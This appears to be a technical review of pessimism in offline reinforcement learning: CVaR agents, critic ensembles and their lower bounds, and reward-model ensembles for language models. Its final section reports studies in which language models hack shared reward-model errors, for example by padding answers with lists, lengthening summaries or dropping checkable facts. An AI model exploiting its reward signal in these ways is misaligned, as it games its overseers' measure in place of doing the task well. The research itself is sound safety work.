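Offline agents can also get bad tails by choosing actions that are missing from the data. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, train a policy to imitate the recorded actions and to improve the estimated CVaR at the same time. They prove a bound on the harm from unfamiliar actions. If a policy takes such actions with probability δ, and all returns lie between Z_min and Z_max, then

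CVaR of the policy ≥ CVaR with familiar actions only − (δ/α) · (Z_max − Z_min).

Suppose returns can range over 1,000 points and 1% of actions are unfamiliar. At a CVaR level of 10%, these actions can lower the CVaR by at most 0.01 / 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points. At a level of 1%, the maximum rises to the full 1,000 points, because the unfamiliar actions could make up the entire tail.

Fukazawa and colleagues' method makes δ small by imitating the data directly. ORAAC draws an imitated action and shifts it, which can move it into a gap between recorded actions. With data from medium and expert policies, they found that 0.8 to 2.0% of their agent's actions were unfamiliar, compared with 2.7 to 10.8% of ORAAC's. They counted an action as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest recorded action was more than three times the typical distance between recorded actions.

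This measure ignores the situation, so an action that is common in one situation counts as familiar in every other. It also gave very different results in two tests. ORAAC's rate on the half-cheetah was 6% in the first, which used five seeds, and 65% in the second, which used three. A lower rate did not always mean a better tail, either. On the hopper, ORAAC took unfamiliar actions more often than the new agent but had a better CVaR (375 compared with −167).

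Familiar actions can also be unsafe. In the point-robot task, ORAAC imitated data from a risk-neutral agent that had often crossed the dangerous zone. ORAAC's CVaR was −64, worse than the −52 and −43 of the two risk-neutral methods it was compared with. Ma and colleagues attribute ORAAC's poor result to the imitation.

The new agent had the best CVaR on five of Fukazawa and colleagues' six robot datasets. On the sixth, the hopper with medium and expert data, its CVaR was −167, worse than the −9 achieved by FlowQL, a risk-neutral algorithm. Each CVaR at 10% comes from 50 test runs, ten for each of five seeds, so it depends on only the five worst runs.

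FlowQL uses a flow policy, which turns random starting numbers into actions, while the main risk-averse agent uses diffusion instead. Fukazawa and colleagues also built a risk-averse agent with a flow policy, which is a fairer match for FlowQL. They evaluated both at a point fixed in advance rather than choosing the best version of each afterwards. The table gives CVaR at 10% with standard errors over five seeds. "Replay" data come from the training history of the medium agent.

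| Robot and data | Risk-averse flow policy | FlowQL (risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 3,735 ± 828 | 4,025 ± 230 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | 1,500 ± 394 | 568 ± 257 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 356 ± 987 | 448 ± 209 |
| Walker, replay | 8 ± 36 | −30 ± 111 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | −120 ± 56 | 78 ± 61 |
| Hopper, replay | −37 ± 28 | −33 ± 43 |

FlowQL has the better CVaR in four of the six rows, but only two of the six gaps reach about two standard errors. The risk-averse agent is better in one of those two (the half-cheetah with replay data) and FlowQL is better in the other (the hopper with medium and expert data). The other four gaps are compatible with no difference.

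The diffusion agent's record was also weaker in this evaluation. It had a better CVaR than DiffusionQL, a risk-neutral algorithm with the same kind of policy, on all six datasets in the main results but on only three in the fixed evaluation.

FlowQL is labeled risk-neutral, and its critic ignored the tail, but its tuning gave it an advantage. Fukazawa and colleagues tuned one of its settings separately for each task and, by default, kept the setting with the best measured CVaR. This selection was a form of risk aversion based on returns from actual runs, so it did not depend on the critic's estimate of the tail.

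### Allowing for errors in the predicted distribution

An agent can also plan for the possibility that its critic is wrong. In *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Woo (2025) borrow the idea of model risk from finance. Their agent considers a set of plausible distributions around the critic's prediction and maximises the worst CVaR in that set, rather than the CVaR of the prediction itself.

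The method trains several critics and takes the lowest of their predicted means, μ, and the highest of their predicted standard deviations, σ. The plausible distributions all have this mean and standard deviation, and they lie within a certain distance of the most pessimistic critic's prediction. This distance grows as the critics disagree more. If it is large enough to have no effect, the worst possible CVaR is

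μ − σ · √((1 − α)/α).

With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this gives 40 at a level of 10%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of about 65. At a level of 50%, the two figures are 80 and 84, so the shape of the distribution matters much less. The method therefore protects against errors in the assumed shape, but it still relies on the critics for the mean and standard deviation.

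Yoo and Woo report 11.2% to 18.5% less risk than the best earlier method in a currency-trading simulation. They trained their agent with five random seeds and tested each version in 1,000 runs. For CVaR at 50%, their agent scored 557 ± 173 and the best rival scored 454 ± 12, which is 18.5% lower, but this gap is uncertain because their agent's scores varied widely. For a second risk measure, which counts every outcome but gives more weight to the worse ones, the scores were 1,640 ± 58 and 1,308 ± 90, a clearer difference of about 20%.

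The rival is also risk-averse, so these results do not show whether either agent has a better tail than a risk-neutral one. They do suggest that errors in the critic hurt performance. Yoo and Woo repeated the currency experiment with four combinations of other design choices. Adding the allowance for model risk raised the CVaR in all four, although the ranges overlapped in some. In the weakest combination, the CVaR rose from 154 ± 39 to 278 ± 94.

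Yoo and Woo also tested ORAAC and CODAC on a drone that has to avoid obstacles in the wind. Both had worse tails than the policy that collected the data, with a CVaR at 50% of −88 for ORAAC and −426 for CODAC, compared with 79 for that policy. But their averages were also far lower than the policy's 379, with ORAAC at 92 and CODAC lower still, so this is a general failure to learn rather than a specific failure to judge the tail.

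Technical choices such as input rescaling had a large effect on these scores. Without rescaling, CODAC's CVaR in the drone task was about −7,460. In the currency task, rescaling raised CODAC's CVaR from about zero to 250 but left ORAAC with an average and a CVaR of exactly zero, probably because ORAAC stopped trading. Comparisons between different algorithms are therefore weak evidence about risk aversion, even when the gap is large.

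### Limits on estimated cost

An agent that must keep a cost below a limit may accept actions that break the limit if its critic underestimates their cost. Whether this makes a CVaR limit less safe than a limit on average cost depends on which actions' costs the critic underestimates.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and there are two actions. Action A earns a reward of 10, with an average cost of 18 and a CVaR of 30. Action B earns 8, with an average cost of 15 and a CVaR of 60, but the critic predicts a CVaR of 22. The critic's other predictions are correct. An agent that limits the average cost can take either action and chooses A for its higher reward. An agent that limits CVaR rejects A and takes B, so its true tail cost is twice as high.

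This reversal cannot happen if the critic underestimates every CVaR by the same amount. If that amount is 10, the agent that limits CVaR accepts any action with a true CVaR of up to 35 and takes the one with the highest reward. An agent that limits average cost can choose from all of those actions and possibly more, because a predicted average cost is never higher than the CVaR of the same predicted distribution. Unless rewards are tied, this second agent takes either the same action or one with a true CVaR above 35. The agent that limits CVaR therefore does not have the worse tail, though both agents may break the limit.

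The agent can instead be penalized by λ times the estimated CVaR. Adjusting λ according to measured costs, as Keswani and colleagues do, corrects for a critic that underestimates every action equally, because violations raise λ until the agent becomes more careful. In the example with A and B, this adjustment makes things worse. The agent takes B whenever λ is above 0.25, since 8 − 22λ is then greater than 10 − 30λ. B's high measured cost raises λ further, which makes B look even better compared with A. Only a more accurate estimate of B's CVaR breaks this cycle. An agent that keeps collecting data can get one from its own violations, but an offline agent cannot.

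### Reversal, overcaution and success

The table sorts the main comparisons between risk-averse and risk-neutral agents by their true tails. Higher CVaRs are better. The CVaR level is 5% for the maze and 10% for the other figures.

| Comparison | Risk-averse CVaR | Risk-neutral CVaR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, standard CVaR training | −32 | −63 | Overcaution |
| Maze, CVaR only when acting | −39 | −73 | Overcaution |
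| Server task, standard CVaR training | Tail cost a third lower | | Success, with a high average cost |
| ORAAC, six robot datasets | Better on all six | | Success, though one gap is within the noise |
| CODAC, point-robot navigation | −14.7 | −52.0 | Success |
| Car with speed penalties, WCPG | 15.8 | 15.6 | No difference |
| Driving game, standard CVaR training | Worse | | Reversal, but without a critic |
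| Hopper with medium data, offline WCPG | −87 | 1,008 | Reversal, with a general failure to learn |
| Walker with medium data, CODAC | 902 | 1,159 | Reversal, possibly from noisy tail estimates |
| Hopper with medium and expert data, flow policy | −120 | 78 | Reversal, cause unknown |

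## When does an ensemble's lower bound stop being a lower bound?

An ensemble's lower bound fails when its critics share an overestimate larger than the amount subtracted for their disagreement. If their estimates also vary less for a harmful action than for a good one, the lower bound can rank the harmful action higher even when the plain average ranks the two correctly.

### Shared and individual error

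The prediction of critic i for an action can be written as

Q_i = Q + b + e_i,

where Q is the true average return, b is the error that all critics share, and e_i is the individual error of critic i. Shared errors come from what the critics have in common, such as the dataset and the network design. Individual errors come from what differs, such as the random starting weights.

Averaging reduces the individual errors e_i but not the shared error b. If b and e_i each have a standard deviation of 1, one critic is typically off by √2 = 1.41, the average of five by √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10, and the average of a hundred by about 1. Disagreement also reflects only the individual errors, because b cancels when we subtract one prediction from another, so the allowance k · s(a) is the same whether the shared error is zero or a hundred points. With many critics, the lower bound holds only if b is no larger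 than k · s(a). The same applies to reward models that learn the same mistake from the same preference data.

In this example with invented numbers, two critics rate two actions. Each action's return is fixed, so its CVaR equals its average.

| | Good action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Predictions of the two critics | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| Average prediction | 1.0 | 0.9 |
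| Penalty (one standard deviation) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lower bound | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An agent that uses the critics' average picks the good action, while one that uses the lower bound picks the harmful action. Both critics overrate the harmful action by almost six points, but they differ by only 0.2, so the penalty for disagreement is tiny. More pessimism makes the choice worse, because the lower bound favours the harmful action for every penalty weight k above 0.25. At k = 4, it rates the harmful action at 0.5 and the good one at −1.

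Pessimism is dangerous when the critics share a large error about a harmful action but disagree little about its value. The shared error alone is not enough. If the critics disagreed equally about this action and a better one, the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged, and if they disagreed more about the harmful one, the penalty would help.

Research on ensembles outside reinforcement learning is mixed on how often this happens. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates uncertainty due to random training choices from uncertainty due to the particular sample of data. In its experiments, the first kind was larger, and ensembles captured it closely. But neither kind includes errors that would remain with both a new sample and new starting weights, such as the error on a dangerous action that no dataset of that type contains.

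*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks had different weights but made nearly the same predictions. They agreed even on shifted data, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the standard score for probabilistic predictions there by less than 3%. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), concludes that ensembles still set the standard, but that researchers lack a good theory of how diversity among members relates to reliable uncertainty estimates on shifted data.

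### A bound for one action and a bound for the best of many

Selecting among actions can also break a lower bound that is reliable for each action separately. Instead of an ensemble, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies its own uncertainty estimate. If that estimate is accurate, the true value of a given action has a 99.87% probability of lying above the mean minus three standard deviations. But the controller compares several hundred actions and takes the one with the highest bound, and the paper notes that this probability does not apply to the selected action.

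If each of 300 actions has a bound that holds with probability 0.9987, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high is 1 − 0.9987³⁰⁰, or about a third. Similar actions usually have similar errors, so the real figure should be lower. But the optimizer's curse applies to bounds too, so the chosen action's bound is more likely to be too high than a typical one.

Some researchers don't claim that disagreement gives a valid bound. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the gap between two averaged predictions to help rank treatments, but states that the gap is not a probability of clinical safety.

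### How pessimistic targets can produce optimism

The critics in an ensemble learn from targets that contain their own predictions, so the way an algorithm builds these targets affects both the average and the disagreement. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared two ways of building them. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own prediction for the next step:

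y_i = r + γ · Q_i(s′, a′).

With shared pessimistic targets, all critics learn from the same lower bound:

y = r + γ · [m(s′, a′) − s(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, and m and s are again the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions. After training, both methods subtract the standard deviation of the final predictions to get the lower bound. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that most earlier ensemble methods used shared targets.

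Shared targets look like the more cautious choice, because they subtract a penalty at every step. But a network that learns from lower targets does not necessarily predict lower values everywhere. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that the critics fit a straight line through targets at positions 1 and 2 and extend it to position 3. The prediction there is

2 · (target at 2) − (target at 1).

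Lowering the target at position 1 tilts the line and raises the prediction at position 3. If the shared penalty is 1.0 at position 1 and 0.2 at position 2, the prediction at position 3 changes by −2 × 0.2 + 1.0 = +0.6. If the critics still disagree by 0.1 at position 3, subtracting that amount leaves the final lower bound 0.5 above the estimate made without any pessimism.

Independent targets avoid this problem. Each critic carries its own errors from positions 1 and 2 to position 3, and the ensemble takes the standard deviation across critics only afterwards. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the result is always a penalty. If the errors are unrelated, the penalty in this example is √(0.1² + 0.4² + 1.0²) = 1.08.

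Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely wide networks. Let d_i be the part of critic i's predictions that comes from its random starting weights, and let B be a matrix that describes how values at each recorded step affect the others after many rounds of training. The penalties are then

independent targets: √E[(B · d_i)²],

shared targets: B · √E[d_i²],

where E averages over the critics, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. With independent targets, the errors pass through B before the ensemble measures their spread. With shared targets the order is reversed, and a negative entry in B can turn the penalty into a bonus.

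If B has no negative entries, shared targets have the opposite fault. Their penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. For 100 steps with uncorrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and no discounting, the shared penalty is 10 and the independent one is 1. Shared targets can therefore make an agent much too cautious or not cautious at all, depending on how the network generalises.

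Even with independent targets, the theorem guarantees only that the penalty is never negative, not that it is large enough. The critics in the theorem differ only in their starting weights, so they all share any error that comes from the data, and that error adds nothing to the penalty.

### The toy simulations

To show that the bonus can occur in practice, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random datasets. Each had five runs of five steps, with 30 numbers describing each situation and 30 describing each action. The critics were linear models, and the discount factor was 0.5. Ghasemipour and colleagues filtered out the datasets on which training could diverge and checked the sign of the penalty in the rest. In 221 of those, at least one situation-action pair received a bonus.

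The 221 cases are 22% of all the datasets and at least that share of those that passed the filter, but the number that passed was not reported. A case counted even if only one of its 25 steps had a bonus. With 25 steps and 60 input numbers, these critics had to extrapolate a great deal, which makes negative weights likely. The simulation shows that the problem is easy to produce, but no agent chose actions in it, so it doesn't show how often the bonus leads to a worse policy.

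In another toy task, shared targets worked well. An agent moves steadily to the right along a line, and the data omit the middle section. The critics should be uncertain to the left of this gap, because the agent will have to cross it, and certain to the right. Independent targets produced this pattern, and shared targets gave a similar lower bound.

Disagreement on the same task also depended on how the networks' weights were scaled. With the type of network the theorem describes, disagreement became very small as the networks grew wider, even with independent targets. With a different scaling, which lets very wide networks learn features from the data, disagreement kept the correct pattern.

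### Independent critics in practice

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline algorithm called MSG around independent targets. Its policy maximises m − k · s, with k set to 4 or 8 in the main experiments. MSG can also add a penalty like that of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which they found can be necessary when the data come only from experts. Such data contain no examples of bad actions, so the ensemble cannot predict their values accurately.

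The hardest tests were the antmaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning from recordings of other journeys. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the scores are effectively percentage success rates. The table compares MSG with the published results of CQL and IQL. IQL was the best earlier method on most of these tasks. "Play" and "diverse" are two ways of collecting the data.

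| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

MSG's advantage is largest in the large mazes, where 64 critics also did much better than four. But the ensemble doesn't account for all of the advantage, because five of the six results with 64 critics, all except the large maze with play data, also used the CQL-style penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues also report the best of eight settings for each task, which inflates the scores somewhat.

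The ablations are more informative about independence because they changed only two lines of code. With shared targets based on either the lower bound or the lowest prediction, the agent failed completely on the medium and large antmaze tasks, whether it had four critics or 64. On simpler tasks with the half-cheetah, hopper and walker robots, four critics with a shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. Four critics with a shared minimum performed as well as MSG according to the main text, but clearly worse according to the appendix. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped sharply on seven of the twelve datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. Most of these comparisons used only two random seeds per setting, but the antmaze failures are too large to be noise.

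The ablations compare returns, so we can't tell from them whether the shared targets made the agents too optimistic or too cautious. The drop in returns with 64 critics suggests the agents were too cautious, at least when they used the minimum prediction. If predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below, so going from four critics to 64 more than doubles the penalty.

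The antmaze scores also cannot show a reversal at the usual CVaR level of 10%. An agent that fails in more than 10% of its runs has a CVaR of zero, whether it succeeds in 70% of them or in none.

With 64 separate networks, MSG trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less computation, including one in which the critics share all their layers except the last. These did well on the simpler robot tasks but were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. Critics that share layers are also likely to share more of their errors, although the experiments did not measure this.

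### Later designs

Some later algorithms adopted independent targets. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines them with a more flexible type of policy. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that diversity can collapse when critics share targets. On every medium and large antmaze dataset, its version with four independent critics scored at least 10 points higher than its version that takes the minimum of two critics, which scored between 10 and 53. The two versions also differ in the number of critics and the form of the penalty, so independence may account for only part of the gain.

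Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an intermediate design. Each critic has its own target, but all of them subtract the same penalty inside it:

y_i = r + γ · [Q_i(s′, a′) − β · s(s′, a′)].

This preserves the disagreement between critics. But the network still extrapolates the common penalty, which could therefore raise some predictions, as in the straight-line example. Bai and colleagues found that the penalty inside the target was not enough to control predictions for unfamiliar actions, so they also lower those predictions directly, by an amount that depends on the critics' disagreement about each action.

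Shared targets are still used. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics on a single target, from which it subtracts a multiple of their spread, and *UNIQ* (2026) also subtracts disagreement from its target.

### The lower of two critics

The most common form of shared pessimism uses only two critics and builds the target from the lower prediction. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced this method, clipped double Q-learning, in 2018. It counters the effect of the optimizer's curse on the targets. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the minimum is another penalty for disagreement:

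min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

It therefore also misses errors that the critics share. In the two-action example, the minimum gives 0.5 for the good action and 0.8 for the harmful one, just as the lower bound does.

Even without shared error, the minimum can be too high or too low. Suppose the agent chooses among equally good actions, and each critic has an unrelated normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average error of the estimate for the chosen action.

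| Actions to choose from | Average of two critics | Minimum of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 10 | +1.09 | +0.68 |

With two actions, the overestimate and the underestimate from taking the minimum almost cancel. With one action, there is no overestimate to correct, so the minimum only adds an underestimate. With ten actions, the minimum removes less than half of the overestimate.

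The usual argument for taking the minimum is that overestimation does more harm than underestimation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that underestimation may only slow improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the policy towards actions that only appear valuable. But a penalty can also change the ranking of actions. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two actions in which too large a penalty makes the worse one look better, so the agent stops exploring the better one.

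### When the minimum helps

Several experiments support taking the minimum across critics. In *ADDQ* (2025), it clearly outperformed a single critic and an older two-critic method on simulated robots. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) found that it stabilised the training of distributional critics, where overestimation can affect whole regions of the predicted distribution as well as its average.

In other experiments, averaging the critics worked better than taking their minimum. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) trained large critics with several techniques to keep their predictions stable, including layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Switching from the average to the minimum was one of the most damaging changes they tested.

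Their results also show why averaging can be risky without such techniques. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where all agents used the average, the stabilised critic predicted a mean value of 58, and its agent reached a final return of 764. A plain network predicted about 120,000, and its agent reached 167.

Two studies of humanoid robots by overlapping teams fit this explanation. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) used no layer normalisation and found that the minimum generally did better. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) found that the average did better after adding layer normalisation. The second study's test also used a different algorithm, so normalisation was not the only difference.

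The minimum can also lead an agent to collect poor data. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) kept the critics at full size but shrank the policy network, in some cases to 1% of its usual size. The critics then predicted lower values, and the agent's actions became less varied. A full-size policy trained on data collected by the smaller ones also performed worse, which suggests that the data were part of the problem. Replacing the minimum with the average, or even the maximum, often restored much of the lost performance. With this change, the small policy did better on one hopping task than the full-size policy had done with the minimum.

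Taking the minimum over more critics makes the estimate more pessimistic, but an algorithm can combine critics in other ways. Keswani and colleagues trained several pairs of reward critics and took the minimum within each pair. Averaging these minimums gave better results than using the lowest one, and they attribute the difference to the lowest one being too pessimistic.

These studies measured average performance, so the harm they found is overcaution, not a reversal. They also let the agent collect new data, which creates another difference between overestimates and underestimates. The agent corrects an overestimate when it tries the action, but it may never try an action it underrates.

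Overestimates also persist in offline learning. Consistent with this, *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two established offline methods did worse on two tasks without their second critic. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a moderate penalty worked best, and that adding critics helped only until there were a modest number of them.

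How much the critics' errors matter also depends on how far the policy can exploit them. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) compared ensembles of ten and two critics on ten offline tasks. Going from ten critics to two lowered the average success rate from 37% to 30% for an existing method, and from 73% to 69% for a version that limits how far each update can move the policy. The limited version with two critics still succeeded far more often than the existing method with ten.

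## Do reward-model ensembles stop a language model from exploiting the reward?

Ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not stop it. A language model trained against an ensemble usually gives better answers than one trained against a single reward model. But if every member overrates the same kind of answer, the language model learns to produce that kind of answer. Combining the scores pessimistically has worked better than averaging them in some experiments and worse in others.

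### Combining the scores

Researchers combine the scores of several reward models much as they combine the predictions of several critics. They take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (the penalised mean). The penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation in some papers and of the variance in others.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such rules as limits or approximations of a single formula. One route to it is to plan for a distribution of scores somewhat worse than the one the reward models give. The standard formula for this kind of planning is

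−(1/γ) · log(average of exp(−γ · r_i)),

where r_i is the score from model i. This is entropic risk applied to scores instead of losses. For scores of 1, 2 and 3, a γ close to zero gives the mean, 2. With γ = 1 the result is 1.69, close to the mean minus half the variance (1.67), and with γ = 10 it is 1.11, close to the minimum.

Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for a prompt does not change the preferences that model predicts, but it can change which answer the minimum or the penalised mean ranks highest. Suppose model 1 gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 2, and model 2 gives them 3 and 0. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If model 2 added 5 points to both of its scores, the minimum would be 1 for A and 2 for B, so B would win. The mean prefers A in both cases. To keep the constant from being arbitrary, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping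 or Herding?*, add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

There are two common ways to use the combined score. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reward for an answer includes the penalty for drifting from the original model:

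combined score − β · log(p / p₀),

where p is the answer's probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. Best-of-n selection also moves the distribution of answers, but slowly. Its divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

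The rules also work without separate reward models. Some methods train a language model directly on preference data, and log(p / p₀) serves as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of several of these rewards.

### Gains over a single model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. Five much smaller reward models learned from these labels. They trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

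In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved on the average single reward model. The large model's score for the chosen answers rose by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the large model's score while the ensemble's score kept rising. This did not happen with the minimum or the penalised mean.

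In PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% during training on the penalised mean. Training on the mean had evidently moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated. This suggests that pessimism helped by giving lower scores to answers on which the reward models disagreed.

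### Why pretraining seeds matter

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes, with a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data.

The reward models' scores differed much more on the answers that selection favoured. In one task, each of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The chosen summary was 2.21 points better than average on that model's scores, 1.96 points better on the scores of models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points better on those of models with a different seed. This overestimate is the optimizer's curse again, and models with the same pretraining seed revealed less than half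 as much of it as models with a different one.

Fine-tuning builds on features learned in pretraining, so two reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. A new pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the sample of text, so an ensemble with five pretraining seeds makes more varied errors than one with five fine-tuning seeds. In the summary task, the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with the mean of five pretraining seeds.

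The next table gives this win rate for each rule, using ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds. The evaluator was a still larger reward model. The helpfulness task is to continue a conversation as a digital assistant by choosing among 32 answers.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
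| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but the plain mean beat both pessimistic rules in five of the six rows. The exception is the smallest reward model on summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that variance between the models was a bigger problem.

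Reinforcement learning shifts the language model's output much further than choosing among 64 answers does. The table below gives the evaluator's average score on the summary task after PPO with the smallest reward models.

| KL penalty | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
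| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | −0.96 |

With the weakest penalty, all three scores collapsed, though the ensembles made the collapse later and milder. With larger reward models, the evaluator's scores did not fall for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. But this evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model, detected more reward hacking when it judged the answers.

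### Flaws that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected the answers and found several kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on human preferences for summaries doubled the length of the summaries and of the passages they copied. Training for factual consistency instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

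Disagreement among the reward models does not reveal the flaws they share on extreme answers, because the preference data contain few such answers. The models tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but too little about answers far from the data. Training can therefore move a language model toward answers that all the reward models misjudge in the same direction.

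The evidence on lists is less clear. Lists appeared in about half of the answers for the ensemble, but for only three of the five individual reward models. The ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, and using the minimum would have given the other two models more influence.

### How much selection can exploit

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much damage the remaining errors can do. They write the average score of an ensemble for answer a as

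R(a) = q(a) + b + e(a),

where q is the answer's true quality. The offset b is the same for every answer to the prompt, while the error e depends on the answer. A judge that overrates all answers about cooking has an offset, and a judge that overrates long answers has a response-dependent error.

Suppose the ensemble picks answer w although answer t is truly the best. Since w has the higher score,

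q(w) + b + e(w) ≥ q(t) + b + e(t).

The offset cancels, which leaves

q(t) − q(w) ≤ e(w) − e(t).

The loss of quality therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K candidate answers. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, the average loss is at most

2 · √(2v · log K).

For v = 0.6, this is 4.1 points with 32 candidates and 5.8 with 1,024. The offset can make the winning score misleading, but it doesn't change which answer wins.

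Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces v only up to a point, because averaging leaves their shared errors in place. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This limit applies to averaging scores, not to taking their minimum, but pessimism does not remove shared errors either.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Unanimous high scores are as consistent with a good answer as with a mediocre one that every judge overrates. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, but can't distinguish random noise in that measure from an error that all the judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this problem, but good ones are hard to find. Two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21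 on open-ended prompts.

In a further test, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean of five judges selected a correct solution for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalised mean each selected one for 13, and the best single judge selected one for 9. The one-problem advantage of the pessimistic rules is well within chance variation. The gain from using an ensemble was small but clearer, at 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

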